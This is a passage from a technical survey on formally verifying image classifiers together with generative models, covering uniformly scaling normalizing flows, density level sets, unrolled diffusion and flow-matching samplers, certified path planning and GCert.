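A flow can be piecewise affine without having a constant determinant, and vice versa. LU-Net, for example, follows each such matrix with a leaky ReLU, whose slope differs for positive and negative inputs. The determinant therefore changes wherever a unit's input changes sign.

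| Flow layer | Piecewise affine | Constant determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling with a ReLU conditioner | Yes | Yes |
| Additive coupling with layer normalization in the conditioner | No | Yes |
| Invertible affine map | Yes | Yes |
| LU-Net layer with leaky ReLU | Yes | No |
| Affine coupling, as in RealNVP and Glow | No | No |

A flow with a constant determinant is called uniformly scaling. *VeriFlow* (AAAI 2026) proposes a flow that is uniformly scaling and piecewise affine. Each block applies an affine map, then an additive coupling layer, then the inverse of the affine map. The determinants of the two affine maps cancel, so every block preserves volume, and a final affine layer sets the overall scale. A full matrix for 784 pixels would have about 615,000 entries, so the design reuses one small matrix at every pixel position.

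### Density level sets as latent sets

An upper density level set contains every image whose density exceeds a threshold t. One can choose t so that the set holds a given share q of the flow's output, such as 90%. No other set with the same share has a smaller volume, which makes the level set a natural definition of "typical images".

This set can have a very complicated shape in image space. The main theoretical result of *VeriFlow* is that the set has a simple shape in latent space if the flow is uniformly scaling and its base distribution, the distribution of z, has the right form.

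When the determinant is constant, the change-of-variables rule becomes p(x) = c·p(z) for a fixed c. The density of x therefore exceeds t exactly when the density of z exceeds t/c, so the flow maps level sets in latent space to level sets in image space. Corresponding sets have the same probability, because x lies in one exactly when its latent vector z lies in the other.

Now suppose that the density of z depends only on the length ‖z‖ and falls as the length grows. The latent level set is then a ball ‖z‖ < r, and r is the length that a random z stays below with probability q. Whether a linear verifier can represent this ball depends on how one measures length. A standard normal distribution uses ordinary Euclidean length, which gives a round ball and a quadratic constraint. With the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any entry, the ball is the box −r ≤ zᵢ ≤ r. With the L1 norm, the sum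 of the absolute values, one can add a helper variable uᵢ for each latent number and require

−uᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ uᵢ ≤ r.

That is 1,569 linear constraints for 784 latent numbers.

People can also design the base distribution. They choose a distribution ρ for the length of z and spread the probability for each length over the surface of the corresponding ball. If V(r) is the volume of the ball of radius r, the density is

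p(z) = ρ(‖z‖)/V′(‖z‖).

If ρ, the distribution of the length of z, puts 90% of lengths below 1.5, the ball of radius 1.5 has a latent coverage of 90%, whether z has two entries or 784. If z is standard normal, a box with 90% coverage must grow with the dimension, and its corners are far from any likely sample. If the base distribution is built on the L∞ norm, the corners of the box have the same density as the rest of its surface.

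A latent box for a GAN or a VAE also has a known coverage, but it needn't contain the most typical images. For example, suppose a generator has one latent number z, drawn from a standard normal, and returns 4z when z is negative and z otherwise. The image at z = −0.1 has a density of 0.10, because the generator stretches negative values by a factor of four. The image at z = 1 has a density of 0.24, so it is more typical, but the box from −0.5 to 0.5 contains only the first image.

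A GAN also usually has fewer latent dimensions than pixels, so its images form a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space and have no density there in the usual sense. A VAE defines a density if one counts the noise in the decoder's output, but computing it requires averaging over all latent vectors.

Flows also allow a direct check against real images. *VeriFlow* recommends computing the latent vectors of held-out images and, if their lengths differ moderately from the intended distribution, adjusting r until the ball contains the desired share of those images. A proof over the ball then covers a measured share of real data and all the images generated from the other points in the ball. None of the GAN or VAE proofs over boxes came with such a figure.

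### Experiments on handwritten digits

The main verification experiment in *VeriFlow* uses a flow trained on images of handwritten zeros. The flow has 784 latent dimensions, one coupling block and a base distribution built on the L1 norm. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network with 91% accuracy, which is low for this dataset. *VeriFlow* used a small classifier so that the running times would mostly reflect the flow.

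The goal was to prove a form of global robustness: for every z in the level set and every image x′ within a distance ε of G(z), the classifier should give G(z) and x′ the same label. The query contains two copies of the classifier, and α,β-CROWN doesn't support properties of this type, so the proof used Marabou. With ε = 0.001, it took 3.7 seconds. Proving local robustness one image at a time took longer than that in total after about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN.

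These times are for a small box that contains less than 1% of the intended level set. The team substituted the box because Marabou behaved erratically when the query combined several networks. They acknowledge that the times may be optimistic.

The global proof looks much worse next to local proofs when one considers the size of its box. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 zeros, and the team suggests that a global proof could save time once 20% of them need to be verified. But if "less than 1%" refers to probability, the box would contain the latent vectors of fewer than ten test images, and local proofs for ten images take about a fifth of a second. Covering the whole level set would require at least 100 such boxes, or more than six minutes at 3.7 seconds each, while local proofs for all 1,000 zeros would take about 22 seconds. The global proof also covers infinitely many images between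 the test images, which is a better argument for it than speed.

The property is also very weak. An image file normally stores 256 grey levels, and a change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of one level.

With ε = 0.1, the property was false, and Marabou found a counterexample to the global version in less time than 23 local searches took. But a single local counterexample at a generated image also disproves global robustness, so this comparison doesn't show an advantage for the global query.

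The team also tested how well the flow had learned the digits. For zeros, the distribution of latent vector lengths fitted well, with a largest gap of 0.0375 between the real and intended cumulative distributions. A set meant to hold 90% of zeros would therefore hold between about 86% and 94% of the sample. The latent vectors failed the test of radial symmetry. Each latent number should be positive as often as negative under the intended base distribution, but only about half of the 784 passed this check. The directions of the vectors were not evenly spread either.

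The team concludes that the learned level sets contain the true ones along with some images that don't resemble digits. A poster for *VeriFlow* calls such over-approximation admissible for verification. A proof over the larger set is still valid and covers more images than necessary, but it is harder to obtain, and counterexamples may be unrealistic. The good fit of the lengths shows only that a level set holds about the right share of real digits, which may not be the most typical ones.

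### Larger latent regions and extreme points

The 2024 version of *VeriFlow* includes further experiments on digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The flows have three additive coupling layers, and the classifiers have one to 15 layers. The team tested whether each classifier labels every image from part of a level set as zero, and compared Marabou with ERAN, a bound propagation tool.

For a small latent region, both tools finished within seconds, in time roughly proportional to the classifier's depth, although ERAN was up to 70 times faster. The size of the latent region affected the time far more than depth did. With a one-layer classifier and a larger region, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a proof that took ERAN 20 milliseconds. The team suspects that Marabou's initial bounds had almost settled the smaller regions, leaving little to search.

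All these regions lay inside the level set that holds the densest 1% of the flow's output, so the latent coverage was below 1%. ERAN's method must start from a zonotope, a type of symmetric shape that includes boxes, and an L1 ball in 100 dimensions isn't one. A box is a poor substitute because the largest cube centred in such a ball fills only about 10⁻⁴² of its volume. A base distribution built on the L∞ norm would avoid this mismatch, but the team's first experiments suggested that the flow would then fit the data worse. Bound propagation methods that accept more general starting sets would also avoid it, but they seemed to have efficiency problems.

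Restricting the search to a level set made counterexamples more realistic. One property required the classifier to be confident whenever it labels an image as a seven. For this property, the solver returned noise without the flow, but an image resembling a seven with the flow and the 1% level set.

Solvers tend to pick extreme points of the latent set, and these often gave unrealistic images. Take a Laplace distribution, whose density depends on the L1 norm. With 100 latent numbers, the level set containing the 1% of draws with the highest density has a radius of about 78. At one of its corners, a single latent number is 78 and the others are zero, while the largest of the 100 numbers in a random draw is typically about 5. Almost no training data therefore maps to points near the corners, even though they lie on the edge of this set.

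To reduce this problem, the team chose a log-normal distribution for the length, with a median of about 2.7 in any dimension. The corners of the 1% level set are then roughly six times as far out as the largest entry in a random draw, compared with 15 times for the Laplace distribution. The density now rises from zero at the origin to a peak at a length of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ before falling, so the true level set has a tiny hole in the middle, which the team ignores.

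The base distribution with log-normal length fit full-size digits best of the three tested. Its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was −2,013, compared with −1,880 for the Laplace distribution and −1,679 for a normal distribution. But it had the worst fit on three simple two-dimensional datasets.

### What a constant determinant costs

A uniformly scaling flow can bend and shear space, but it can't expand one region and compress another. In one dimension, this makes the flow a straight line, so a normal base distribution can produce only normal distributions.

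More dimensions allow more complicated shapes but don't remove the limit. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that flows with a constant determinant can't approximate every distribution, however large the network. It gives a lower bound on their error in KL divergence, the quantity that flow training normally minimises. The best such flow maps the densest part of the data to the centre of the latent space, the next densest part around it, and so on. In the paper's two-dimensional example with two clusters, even this flow gives both clusters the wrong density.

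Draxler and colleagues also show that such a flow has as many density peaks as its base distribution. If the base distribution has a single peak, a thin bridge of high density has to join any two separate clusters of images. The level set used for verification then includes the bridge. If one flow learned all ten digits, some level sets would contain images between a three and an eight, which have no correct label. A proof could fail on those images even if the classifier handled every real digit correctly. VeriFlow uses a separate flow for each digit in its verification experiments, which makes this less likely. A digit with two common styles, such as a seven with or without a crossbar, could still cause the problem.

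*VeriFlow* supports a partial remedy, which is to learn the distribution of latent lengths along with the flow. The model can then adjust how much volume each density level occupies, but a base density that falls with length still has only one peak. If the learned density rises again at some length, the level set may consist of several shells instead of one ball, and a verifier has to handle each one.

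Affine coupling flows don't have this limit. Draxler and colleagues prove that these flows can approximate any distribution under mild conditions. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs doesn't rely on networks that stretch space by extreme factors.

A constant determinant may make a flow only slightly worse in practice. Abu Zaid and colleagues, two of whom also worked on VeriFlow, trained flows that differed only in whether their coupling was additive or affine. The data came from two normal clusters of different shapes, in 2 to 128 dimensions. Both types estimated the density about equally well. The additive flows kept a consistent relation between latent length and density at every dimensionality tested, but for the affine flows this relation broke down at 128 dimensions.

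They also replaced the affine coupling layers in three anomaly detectors, which find defects in photographs of manufactured products. The table gives the average chance, in per cent, that a defective image receives a higher anomaly score than a normal one.

| Detector | MVTec AD, affine | MVTec AD, additive | VisA, affine | VisA, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.3 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
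| U-Flow | 92.7 | 94.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| CFlow | 72.5 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 88.4 |

The additive versions performed about as well or better, and their results varied less between training runs. But these flows work on features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, and the additive versions had extra affine layers. A verifier also needs a generator that produces realistic images, which is a harder task than ranking defects.

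Abu Zaid and colleagues also trained a uniformly scaling flow on the latent space of a VAE, whose decoder turns the flow's output into an image. With this model, a verifier could start from a ball of known probability that has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. The ball would correspond to a density level set in the VAE's latent space, but not in image space, because the decoder doesn't preserve the order of densities. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this model only for anomaly detection.

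### Flows that stretch too much

A determinant of 1 fixes the volume but doesn't limit how far a flow stretches a shape in one direction. If the conditioner in the two-pixel example returns 100·max(0, z₁), the determinant is still 1. With both latent numbers between −1 and 1, x₂ ranges from −1 to 101. The smallest box around the images has an area of 204, but the images fill an area of only 4. Any slack in the bounds on z₁ can also grow by a factor of 100 before it reaches the classifier.

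*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) gives upper bounds on this stretching. If the conditioner has Lipschitz constant L, an additive coupling layer and its inverse each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Ten layers with L = 1 could therefore stretch distances by a factor of up to 1,024. For affine coupling, the paper gives bounds only on a bounded box, because the stretching also depends on the size of the inputs.

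Stretching in the inverse direction makes it harder to tell which photographs a proof covers, although the proof remains valid because the verifier runs the flow only forwards. In the example with a factor of 100, changing x₁ by one grey level out of 256 can shift z₂ by 0.39. Two nearly identical photographs may therefore have latent vectors with one inside Z and the other outside.

Training can make the problem worse. It rewards a flow for giving the training images a high density, and the flow can achieve this by concentrating its output on a very small volume. If it concentrates its output too much, a 90% level set still holds 90% of what the flow generates but may contain far fewer of the real images. In their work on VeriFlow, Abu Zaid and colleagues saw such exploding determinants on many tasks when they trained affine layers without a penalty, so they added one for extreme determinants.

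## Diffusion models

A diffusion model passes the latent vector through the same network repeatedly, whereas a normalizing flow passes it through each layer once. The depth of a diffusion generator therefore depends on the number of sampling steps.

### One denoising step

Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with noise:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where ε is a vector of standard normal numbers. The constant αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 1 to T, so x_T is almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser learns to estimate ε from xₜ and t. Let ε̂ be its estimate.

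To generate an image, the sampler starts with random noise as x_T and works back to x₀. At each step it first estimates the clean image,

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂)/√αₜ,

and then mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜξₜ.

The last term is the fresh noise. ξₜ is a new vector of standard normal numbers and σₜ sets its size. With βₜ = 1 − αₜ/αₜ₋₁ and σₜ² = βₜ(1 − αₜ₋₁)/(1 − αₜ), this is the original sampler, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Setting σₜ to zero gives the deterministic version, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM):

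xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂.

Giacomarra and colleagues explain that both samplers can use the same trained denoiser because they share a training objective. Their appendix omits some factors from the formulas, including the factor √αₜ₋₁ that multiplies the noise DDIM subtracts, so it is a poor basis for encoding a sampler.

Because α and σ are constants, each update is affine in xₜ, ε̂ and ξₜ. A verifier can therefore encode the update exactly, and the only difficult part is the denoiser.

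### What the verifier receives

Most verifiers are built for networks without loops, so one has to unroll the sampler into a single deep network with T copies of the denoiser, each feeding the next. The step number t is a constant within each copy, so it adds no variables.

Unrolling a denoiser with 10,000 ReLUs over 50 steps produces a network with 500,000. The copies of the denoiser share their weights, but this helps the verifier very little because each copy receives different inputs. A ReLU that is stable in one copy may be unstable in the next, and splitting on it in one copy doesn't determine whether it is active in the others.

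The latent vector is as large as the output, and a random sampler needs another noise vector of that size at every step, as *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) describes. The table applies this to a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values.

| Steps | Latent numbers, deterministic | Latent numbers, random | Time for bounds, relative to one step |
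|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 1 |
| 6 | 3,072 | 21,504 | 36 |
| 50 | 3,072 | 156,672 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,072 | 3,075,072 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is a rough estimate for CROWN, the form of linear bound propagation that works backwards from a layer to the latent vector. Full CROWN does this for every non-linear layer. Doubling the number of steps doubles both the number of layers and the average distance back to the latent vector, so the time grows with the square of the number of steps.

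Complete verification looks far worse in theory. For a five-layer generator with five latent numbers and a four-layer classifier of 32 × 32 grey images, the running time of Froese and colleagues' algorithm had an exponent of at most 40. Replacing that generator with six copies of a five-layer ReLU denoiser gives 34 layers in total and 1,024 latent numbers, which raises the exponent to 33 × 1,024 = 33,792. The formula greatly overestimates the difficulty of real problems, but a diffusion model has both many layers and many latent numbers.

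### How repeated steps loosen the bounds

If a square whose two coordinates lie between −1 and 1 is rotated by 45 degrees about its centre, it stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier keeps only this box after each step, every further 45-degree rotation multiplies the width by √2 again. The box is 8 times as wide as the original square after 6 steps and about 34 million times as wide after 50.

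The true set never grows. Six steps rotate the square by 270 degrees, and 50 steps rotate it by six and a quarter full turns, so in both cases it covers exactly the same region as at the start.

Verification tools can produce this error in ordinary use. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes how to bound each coordinate of a system after one time step and repeat the calculation from the resulting set. This set contains every state the system can reach, but if it is a box, the dependence between coordinates is lost at every step.

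A denoising step has a similar problem even with a single pixel, because xₜ appears twice in the update, once directly and once inside ε̂. Suppose that the data are standard normal, in which case the best possible denoiser is ε̂ = √(1 − αₜ) · xₜ. With αₜ = 0.5 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.8, the DDIM update is

xₜ₋₁ = 1.265xₜ − 0.447ε̂, with ε̂ = 0.707xₜ.

The two terms partly cancel, which leaves 0.949xₜ. If xₜ lies between −1 and 1, the next value lies between −0.95 and 0.95. Interval arithmetic treats xₜ and ε̂ as unrelated and returns −1.58 to 1.58.

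Over a sampling run, the factors on xₜ multiply to 1/√α_T, regardless of the number of steps. This is about 157 for a common schedule in which βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Because interval arithmetic can't account for the cancellation, its final range is at least 157 times as wide as the starting range. If each starting number lies between −4 and 4, each pixel's final range is at least as wide as −628 to 628, although real pixel values lie between −1 and 1 on the scale these models normally use. Many samplers clip x̂₀ to that scale, which keeps the range finite, but a range of −1 to 1 for every pixel includes every possible image.

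Linear bounds remove this error when the steps are linear. If the verifier writes each coordinate as a linear expression in the starting noise, the rotated square stays exact after any number of turns, and so does the one-pixel example. A real denoiser is non-linear, so every call adds new error, and later steps can stretch the error from earlier ones. Suppose each step stretches the existing error by 20% and adds 0.01. The total error is 0.10 after 6 steps and about 455 after 50. Without the stretching, the totals would be 0.06 and 0.5. Real growth can be faster, because each call also adds more error as its input ranges widen.

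The direction of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) points out that forward methods approximate each non-linear layer without considering later layers, so the errors accumulate. CROWN takes the later layers into account, and its bounds are often much tighter for moderately more computation.

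The figure of 34 million is too pessimistic for 50-step samplers, because a sampler with more steps usually takes smaller ones. Suppose the square turns by 270 degrees in total. The box grows by a factor of 8 with 6 steps and by about 73 with 50 steps of 5.4 degrees each, and the factor never exceeds 111 however small the steps are. The bounds still get worse with more steps, but they level off if the total path stays the same.

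### Certified path planning with six steps

Giacomarra and colleagues verified six-step deterministic diffusion samplers, and GANs for the same tasks. Both generate paths instead of images. Given a starting position, they return the positions of a vehicle or robot at later time points. The training paths came from a conventional path planner.

The tasks are a U-shaped maze, a left turn at a road junction, a field of obstacles, and a drone flight through a three-dimensional city. A formula in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about time, replaces the classifier at the end of the composed network. In the obstacle task, the path must stay outside every obstacle and eventually reach a small square around the goal and remain there. Checking this requires computing distances, minima and maxima, then applying a yes-or-no test. Giacomarra and colleagues built these operations into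 the network so that it outputs 1 if the path meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. A latent box passes if the lower bound on the output is 1.

To find such boxes, they start from a random latent vector and use gradient ascent to find one whose path meets the requirement by a wide margin. They place a box of ±0.01 around this vector and verify it. If the proof succeeds, they widen the box by 0.005 on each side and verify it again, until a proof fails or the box reaches another one. The certified sampler draws only from these boxes.

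Interval arithmetic gave bounds too loose to use, so the verification used CROWN instead. One round of verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 120 minutes for a diffusion model.

The table shows how often the samplers met the requirement without a proof. "Guided" means gradient ascent adjusted each sample's latent vector. The certified samplers succeed every time by construction.

| Task | GAN | GAN, guided | Diffusion | Diffusion, guided |
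|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% |
| Road junction | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% |
| City | 47% | 99% | Not run | Not run |

Once the proofs were complete, the certified diffusion models produced 200 valid paths in about 2 seconds, compared with an hour for guidance.

Giacomarra and colleagues could not run the diffusion model on the city task. Its latent vector would have had 90 numbers, three for each of 30 time points, and the model needed more than six steps to produce reasonable paths. Six steps are few even for the easier tasks. The study's noise levels give α₆ ≈ 0.25 under the usual quadratic formula, so even the noisiest training examples still contained half the amplitude of the original path. The sampler, however, starts from pure noise, which the denoiser was never trained on.

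The study gives a formula for the latent coverage of the verified boxes but no values. For the diffusion models, the coverage was probably tiny. With 30 latent dimensions, a box of ±0.1 covers at most 10⁻³³ of draws from a normal distribution, and growing a box from ±0.01 to that size takes 19 rounds of verification, or 38 hours. Growing it to ±0.5 would take more than eight days, and the box would still cover at most 3 × 10⁻¹³ of draws. The study used at most five boxes for each diffusion model, and the gradient search kept returning to the same regions.

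The certified paths may also be atypical of the original model. Giacomarra and colleagues conclude that certified samples are at least as likely as guided ones under the original latent distribution. Their figures support this for all four GAN tasks but none of the three diffusion tasks.

### Why diffusion took 60 times as long

The two kinds of generator differed in architecture as well as in the number of steps. The diffusion paths were also shorter, with 17 time points in the maze instead of 24 and 16 at the junction instead of 23. Giacomarra and colleagues gave the diffusion models simpler requirements too, because guidance otherwise failed to find valid paths. Shorter paths and simpler requirements should make verification easier, so a fair comparison might show a larger gap.

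The paper attributes the gap to architecture and latent dimension, but the reported likelihoods suggest that the dimensions differed only modestly. The log-density of k standard normal numbers averages −1.42k, which implies latent dimensions of roughly 14 to 31 for the GANs and 28 to 31 for the diffusion models. The two were almost equal at the road junction. Latent dimension therefore probably explains only a small part of the 60-fold gap.

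Unrolling could explain much more of it. If one denoiser call took as long to verify as the GAN, six calls would take about 36 times as long by the earlier estimate. The study doesn't test this, because all its diffusion models used six steps. Running the same denoiser with one, two, four and six steps on the same latent boxes would show how verification time and tightness change with the number of steps.

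Giacomarra and colleagues also write that verification time for diffusion models grows exponentially with model complexity and latent dimension, but they report no times at different sizes. They may mean that the number of boxes needed for a given coverage can grow exponentially, since the time for a single CROWN calculation doesn't.

### Obstacles in image models

The planners output about 30 numbers, while even a small colour image has thousands. An image denoiser also normally contains self-attention, group normalization, and smooth activations such as SiLU (x multiplied by its sigmoid), and a verifier can only approximate these layers with upper and lower bounds.

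Smooth activations are a bigger problem in an unrolled sampler than in a single network. On a small latent box, many ReLUs are stable and add no error. A smooth unit adds some error whenever its input can vary, and does so again in every copy of the denoiser. The products in attention and the divisions in group normalization also recur at every step. Text-to-image samplers often run the denoiser twice per step, once with the text prompt and once without, and combine the two estimates, which doubles the number of copies.

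Latent diffusion reduces the dimension but adds a decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, represents a 512 × 512 pixel image with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The decoder has its own attention, normalization and smooth activations, and any slack in the bounds from the sampling steps passes through the decoder before reaching the classifier.

Even the smaller array is too large for current methods. The first layer of Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 1.3 million outputs. Storing one linear bound per output, in terms of the 16,384 latent numbers, takes about 86 gigabytes, and a verifier needs both upper and lower bounds. Processing the outputs in batches saves memory, but the verifier still has to compute every coefficient. The whole denoiser has about 860 million parameters, compared with 68 million for the largest complete network in the contest's cGAN benchmark.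 A sampler may also run the denoiser 50 times.

### Continuous-time flows and flow matching

Some generators describe the path from noise to image as continuous motion. A network v gives the velocity at each point and time, and the image is the position at time 1 of a particle that starts at z at time 0:

dx/dt = v(x, t), with x(0) = z.

This is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. Flow matching is a way of training v by regression, without solving the equation during training. Sampling still requires a numerical solver, which calls v repeatedly, as *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) explains. The simplest solver, Euler's method, divides the time into K steps and computes

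x ← x + v(x, t)/K

at each one. A verifier can unroll this just like a diffusion sampler.

A proof can concern either the exact solution of the equation or the solver's output. The classifier receives the solver's output, so a proof about the exact solution also needs a bound on the solver's error. The solver can also be easier to encode. If v is a ReLU network and the steps are fixed, the whole sampler is piecewise affine, which the exact solution generally isn't.

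The motion can also magnify errors. If v has Lipschitz constant L, the map from z to the image stretches distances by at most a factor of e^L, a bound that *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) uses for flow matching. This factor is 2.7 for L = 1 and 148 for L = 5. Limiting the size of the weights during training can keep L small, but the bound may still be very loose. A rotation doesn't stretch distances at all, yet for the square that turns by 270 degrees, L is about 4.7 and the bound is 111, the same as the limit for the boxes.

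A continuous flow preserves the density level sets from the previous section if it is uniformly scaling, meaning that the divergence of v, the rate at which the motion expands volume, is the same everywhere at any given time. Ordinary flow matching doesn't enforce this, so a ball of high-density latent vectors may not contain the most typical images.

#### Neural-ODE reachability

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) presents NNVODE, a tool that bounds the exact solutions of neural ODEs and can combine them with ordinary layers. The results depend heavily on whether v is linear. In a model of adaptive cruise control, the tool took 0.86 seconds to prove that a car keeps a safe distance when the ODE was linear, and 999 seconds when it was non-linear.

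Non-linear ODEs were slow to analyze even with very few dimensions. For a model of an oscillator, the fastest of four methods took 34 seconds. Adding one dimension raised this to 146 seconds, and adding two raised it to 441 seconds, while the other three methods exceeded the two-hour limit. For a cart that balances a pole, NNVODE took 14 minutes to cover two seconds of motion from a starting set only 0.0001 in size, while another tool, JuliaReach, took 36 seconds.

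NNVODE also verified classifiers of handwritten digits, which have far more inputs, but the ODE in each of them was linear. The largest classifier took about 18 minutes per image, and the tool proved all 50 test images robust to changes of half a grey level. This result doesn't help with generators, because a linear ODE can only turn a normal distribution into another normal distribution. Other layers would have to do most of the conversion from normal noise to realistic images.

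Many solvers also choose their step sizes as they go, so two latent vectors in the same box can lead to different sequences of steps, and a proof has to cover all of them. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, restrict the solver to a discrete set of step sizes and represent the possible sequences as a graph. This reduces the running time from exponential in the dimension and the integration time to roughly linear in the dimension and quadratic in the integration time. They applied the method to images of digits and clothing and to time series. The method makes the bounds faster to compute but doesn't guarantee that they are tight, and a proof about a solver with restricted steps doesn't cover a generator that uses a different solver.

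#### A flow-matching policy for a robot

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, computed bounds for a flow-matching model that controls a robot arm. They wanted to know how much the arm's commands change if its camera shifts by up to a millimetre along each axis and rotates by up to a degree around each.

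Simplifying the model avoided most of the obstacles. A fixed encoder reduces the camera images to 32 numbers, and the verified set is a box around those numbers. The flow starts from the encoded images instead of random noise and takes a single Euler step. ReLUs replace the smooth GELU activations, and batch normalization replaces layer normalization, so that only unstable ReLUs add error.

The update x + v(x, t) contains x twice, like the denoising update. Huang and colleagues keep the same variables for both occurrences, so the method can use any cancellation between them.

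Even with one step, the bounds for networks with ordinary training were typically more than 500 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find. Training the network to keep its own bounds narrow reduced this ratio to about 16. The true range may be wider than the attack found, in which case these ratios somewhat overstate how loose the bounds are. For their final safety figure, Huang and colleagues rely on a statistical guarantee from sampled camera positions instead of these bounds.

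After the special training, the arm still succeeded in at least 86% of new trials on the main task, which was putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. But across ten tasks, only three controllers with this training reached an 85% success rate, compared with one trained without it.

### Samplers together with a classifier

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no proof from 2025 or 2026 about a diffusion or flow-matching sampler composed with a classifier, though it may have missed one. The closest results are for the six-step planners, which have a logical formula in place of the classifier, and the one-step robot controller, which has neither a classifier nor random noise.

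*TorchLean* (2026) defines the DDPM and DDIM sampling updates in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proves basic facts about their stability. The definitions make clear exactly which sampler a proof is about, but the theorems don't establish anything about the images a trained denoiser produces.

A line between two latent vectors may be the easiest place to start. With a ReLU denoiser and a deterministic sampler, the method of Mirman and colleagues could in principle follow the line exactly through every step and then through the classifier, without splitting by latent dimension. Each step can cut the line into more pieces, so their number could become too large after a few steps. A proof about a line would also have zero latent coverage.

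## Ways to avoid verifying a large generator exactly

If C(G(z)) is too large to verify, one can train the generator differently, leave the decoder out of the calculation, replace a slow sampler with a faster copy, or accept a guarantee that has a small chance of being wrong. Each option changes what the result applies to. Katz and colleagues, for example, distilled a GAN into a small ReLU network, so their proof covers only the small network.

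### Regularizing the generator

GCert, the method Yuan, Wang and Su present in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, verifies the classifier along lines in latent space. In an ordinary GAN, moving along such a line often changes several things at once, such as a dog's posture and the direction it faces. A small step can also change the image abruptly. GCert therefore imposes independence and continuity on the latent space.

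Independence means that each latent direction changes one feature of the image. To find such directions, GCert computes the generator's Jacobian J at the photograph's latent vector. A small step Δz from that vector changes the image by about J·Δz. GCert splits JᵀJ into a low-rank part and a noise part, then takes the singular vectors of the low-rank part, which are perpendicular to each other. Some of these vectors change the image (about 35 for a generator of 256 × 256 pixel faces), and the rest have almost no effect.

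GCert edits one part of an image by moving z in directions that don't affect the rest. Suppose an eye pixel equals z₁ + z₂ and a background pixel equals z₁. The eye changes fastest in the direction (1, 1), but this also changes the background. Since the background doesn't depend on z₂, GCert projects (1, 1) onto (0, 1), and moving along the result changes only the eye. The background stays exactly the same in this example because both pixels are linear in z. In a real generator, the Jacobian describes only small steps, so larger steps may also change other features.

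Continuity requires that

(1/K)·‖z − z′‖ ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ K·‖z − z′‖

for some constant K, where d measures how different two images look. The upper limit rules out abrupt changes, and the lower limit ensures that different latent vectors give different images. To encourage continuity, training picks two random latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a random λ between 0 and 1, and adds the penalty

‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀))‖

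to the generator's usual loss. The published formula has a minus sign before (1 − λ)G(z₀). This is probably a misprint, because at λ = 0 it would penalise every image that isn't blank.

The penalty is smallest when the image halfway along a line is the pixel-by-pixel average of the images at its ends. For two head poses, that average shows both poses overlaid, so the penalty works against realism. Yuan and colleagues argue that image quality shouldn't suffer because the usual loss remains in place, but adding two losses normally trades one against the other. If the penalty were zero everywhere, the generator would be affine, which would make it very easy to verify but would also make its images poor.

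To certify a photograph, GCert finds its latent vector z, chooses a direction s of length 1 and a maximum distance δ, and verifies C(G(z + t·s)) for every t from 0 to δ. If G and C are both piecewise affine, an exact method can follow the line through the two networks. For a fixed number of layers, the worst-case time is polynomial in the width of the layers, which agrees with the formula of Froese and colleagues for a single input. This speed comes from verifying a line instead of a region and doesn't depend on the regularization, which is there to make the line correspond to one recognisable change.

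Yuan and colleagues applied GCert to five generators, but verified classifiers with only three of them.

| Generator | Images | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 32 × 32 digits | Exact |
| WGAN | 64 × 64 faces | Bounds on the share of the line that keeps its label |
| CycleGAN | 256 × 128 road scenes | Bound propagation |
| BigGAN | 32 × 32 colour photographs | None, only image edits |
| StyleGAN | 256 × 256 faces | None, too large for existing verifiers |

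GCert's pixel ranges were about 40% narrower, and so more precise, than those of DeepG, a tool that computes bounds from the formula for rotation. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the ranges were 0.075 wide on average for GCert and 0.120 for DeepG. For shifts of up to four pixels, the widths were 0.087 and 0.144. GCert took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG more than 2 seconds, but GCert ran on a graphics card and DeepG on ordinary processors.

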